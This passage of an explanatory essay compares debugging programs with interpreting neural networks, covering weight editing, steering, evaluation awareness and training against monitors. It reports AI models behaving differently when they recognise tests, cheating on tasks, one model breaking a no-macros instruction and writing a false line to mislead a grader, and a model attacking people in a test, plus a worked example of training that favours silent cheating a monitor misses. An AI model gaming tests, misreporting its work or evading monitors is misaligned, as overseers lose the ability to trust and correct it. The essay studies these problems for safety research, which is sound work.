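The start-up Guide Labs has tried a method that scales better. Its model Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has 8 billion parameters and must express its internal state as a mixture of concepts before it predicts a word. People or labelling software supplied the names for about 33,000 of the concepts, and the model learned another 100,000 or so by itself. A remainder carries whatever the concepts leave out. The company says the model performs comparably to models trained on two to seven times as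 much text, though it is still far smaller than the leading models. Choosing names before training is the closest anyone has come to a compiler that keeps the programmer's names. But a concept trained to stand for drug allergies may also carry other information, so the names would still need testing.

Readable models resemble programs compiled without optimisation, which run slowly but are easier to debug. A compiler makes the optimised and unoptimised versions from the same source code, so a mistake in that code, like the plus sign in the invoicing program, will be in both. Two networks trained on the same text have no such connection. An explanation of how a readable model summarises records wouldn't show how the hospital's present model does it, so the hospital would have to switch to the readable model for the explanation to apply. The OpenAI group also tried linking its sparse models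 to existing ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary.

### Repairing one thing and leaving the rest alone

A programmer who traces a bug to a mistaken plus sign can fix it by changing one character. When developers find a fault in a neural network, they can retrain the model, edit its weights or steer its activations, but any of these can also affect behaviour that was already correct.

A small calculation shows why editing weights has side effects. Suppose a layer multiplies its input, *k*, by a table of weights, *W*. An editor wants one particular input, *k*\*, to produce a different output, and *d* is the difference between the new output and the old one. The simplest edit adds this to the table:

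Δ*W* = *d* *k*\*<sup>T</sup> / (*k*\* · *k*\*)

The output for *k*\* then changes by exactly *d*, but the output for every other input *k* changes by *d* × (*k* · *k*\*) / (*k*\* · *k*\*). If *k*\* is (1, 0), the input (0, 1) isn't affected, while the input (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change. That may be welcome if that input concerns amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, but if it concerns aspirin, the editor has introduced a new fault.

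In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues used a more careful version of this edit, which disturbs common inputs less, to make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Cohen, Geva and colleagues found in 2023 that edited models often failed to work out what follows from a new fact, for example that Jack Depp is Lily-Rose Depp's brother if he is Johnny Depp's son. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the editing methods. Finding the faulty line in a program usually shows where to make the repair, but Hase and colleagues found in the same year that patching experiments, which show where a model holds a fact, were little help in choosing which layer to edit.

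Steering is imprecise too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. The experiment was meant to test the explanation, not to find the best way of steering, but it shows that even a successful intervention can be far from precise.

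A developer can sometimes repair the cause instead. Anthropic traced the model's Russian replies to badly translated training examples, which a developer can correct before retraining. In this respect, training data is a bit like source code. But retraining may change any of the weights, so the developer has to repeat every earlier test. Some faults also have no single source in the data.

Programmers face a milder form of this problem. Changing a function that fifty other functions call can break any of them, so software teams rerun their tests after every repair. And the hospital's engineer may not need to change the model. Ordinary code could check the summary against the record's list of allergies and add any that are missing, a repair as local as changing the plus sign.

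### Tests that a model recognises

A "heisenbug" is a fault that disappears when someone tries to examine it, usually because the debugger changes the program's timing or memory use. Reading a network's activations has no such effect, since a hook can copy the numbers without altering them. However, a language model can recognise from the text of a test that the scenario is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently.

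In 2025 Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found none. The model had become much better at recognising the tests and then choosing the most ethical action. Interpretability researchers at the company measured the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. Nanda and colleagues recount that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This steering isn't precise enough to show that 8% is the true rate in ordinary use, but the original 0% was clearly misleading.

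Sonnet 4.5 often stated its suspicions, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for this in Claude Opus 4.6. They had the NLA explain the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's side of each conversation, and counted the conversation as aware if at least one explanation referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of conversations counted as aware, and in 7 of those 10 the model never stated any awareness. The method also flagged two of the 50 real coding sessions at Anthropic used as controls, both about designing evaluations.

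The measure is sensitive to mistakes because one explanation in 50 is enough to count a conversation as aware. If each explanation had a 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and the mistakes were independent, the method would flag 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%, of all conversations. The controls suggest that mistakes are much rarer. But with only 50 controls, the true rate of flags in ordinary coding sessions could be from about 1% to 13%, so a score just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence of awareness.

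The measure responded sensibly to experiments. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards the idea of being tested, the NLA detected more awareness on all six evaluations tested, and less when they steered the other way. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers consider the measure useful for comparing tests, but it doesn't show how strongly the model believes it is being tested. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to commit blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because the 50 tokens usually didn't include the short passage where the model stated it.

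Newer models more often consider that they might be in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model didn't necessarily act on that possibility each time. Anthropic's own analysis found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic didn't report whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

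It isn't obvious whether a test will make a model behave better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and other obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but true and false statements about what the test measured changed its results a lot, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly.

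A small experiment on Anthropic's models found a bigger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it tentative. Because the line hinted at what the benchmark measured, the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's better than it first appears.

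Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence for an auditor than it looks. UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research in its tests, but warned that it couldn't rule out an effect of evaluation awareness. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which that model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that these people were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

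Auditors can also make tests harder to recognise. The hospital has an advantage here because it can use old records instead of invented ones, so the model gets exactly the input it would get in daily use. Companies can compare test results with their models' behaviour in real use, as OpenAI has started to do routinely.

### Why training against a monitor can spoil it

If a developer uses a monitor's alerts as a training signal, training can make a network's faults harder for that monitor to detect, whereas finding faults in a program with a debugger doesn't make the next one harder to find.

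Suppose a model earns 1 point in training for passing a task's automatic check by cheating, and on average 0.6 points for working honestly. The developer adds a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and takes away 2 points for any cheating it detects. It catches 90% of the cheating that the model writes about but only 10% of the cheating it doesn't mention:

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
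| Work honestly | 0.6 |
| Cheat and write about it | 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 |
| Cheat without mentioning it | 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 |

Training strengthens whatever scores best, so the model will tend towards cheating silently. The monitor's alerts become rare, and the developer may conclude that the problem is solved. If the monitor had caught 30% of the silent cheating, that behaviour would have scored only 0.4, less than honest work. Training against a monitor can therefore work, but only if the monitor has few gaps.

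Something like this may already happen with the automatic graders that score a model's work. In one training run, a developer instructed Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's explanations described the line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader. NLAs invent details, but the false statement was visible in the code.

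*Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning catches more misbehaviour than watching its actions alone, but warns that this advantage may not hold with different training methods or larger models. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends research into how to preserve it. The brief also acknowledges that training the written reasoning directly could be the safer choice overall, even if that makes the reasoning less informative to monitors. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are already weakening, some faster than they had expected.

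One precaution is to keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only for checking. This applies to probes and NLAs as well as to monitors that read text. It only partly protects the monitor, because a developer who keeps changing the training until the alerts stop is still selecting for models that the monitor can't catch, though more slowly than by training against it directly.

### How much do researchers need to understand?

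Interpretability researchers disagree about how to respond to these difficulties. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, wants the field to keep aiming for a full understanding of how networks work, and he draws on the history of debugging to argue for it. He says that someone who debugs with print statements learns a little from each run and can build up a misleading picture. When they switch to a real debugger, they notice all at once how many of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects understanding a network's mechanisms to help in the same way, especially on questions where a model's outward behaviour fits several explanations, such as whether it is scheming against its developers.

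Gao also thinks that understanding will stay useful longer than quick fixes. A person who repairs software by changing settings until it works again doesn't know when it will next fail, and future AI systems may differ a lot from today's. He cites the weight-sparse models as a sign of progress. In 2022, researchers found a mechanism for completing a sentence with the right name, and it involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. The sparse models produce behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the mechanism in a day. Gao admits that these are new models, which makes them hard to compare with an existing one, and that it may be impossible to fully understand large networks.

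Critics doubt that the goal makes sense, because a large model has absorbed far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. To answer even one question about the model with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines the answer. This is very hard because the network has backup parts that take over when others fail.

Google DeepMind's team instead picks a task that stands in for a real safety problem, tries the simplest methods first and measures whether they work. The shutdown investigation needed only the model's written reasoning and a clearer prompt. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda uses the Sonnet 4.5 case as his main example because subtracting one direction was enough and years of ambitious reverse engineering contributed nothing. He draws a similar lesson from SAEs, which do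 worse than simpler methods at detecting a known concept but are good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. Nanda and colleagues want more researchers to test their methods on practical tasks, but they don't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop.

This approach has its own weakness. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods for looking inside a model take more resources than methods that only read its output and have to compete with them, so the research that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. One commenter on the DeepMind team's essay asks whether Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance how their work would be useful. The team answers that a practical task can itself measure understanding, as the game with the hidden objective does, because players win only by finding out why the model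 behaves as it does.

The debugger comparison supports Gao less than he suggests. The programmer who used dbx on `dumpcore` found the empty pointer by reading two lines of code and a few values, without needing to understand the rest of the program. This is much closer to how DeepMind works. But dbx could show those values only because a compiler had translated the whole program and kept an accurate record of where everything went. Gao's programme attempts to reconstruct a similar record for networks, and if it succeeded, practical investigations would become much more reliable.

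The choice also depends on what someone needs to find out. To explain a missing allergy, the hospital needs a testable cause and a working remedy, and simple methods may supply both. A regulator who wanted proof that a model has no hidden faults would need something much closer to full understanding. Nanda considers that aim too narrow for the field, and according to Wiblin, who interviewed him, he no longer sees a way to reliably understand what AI systems are thinking.
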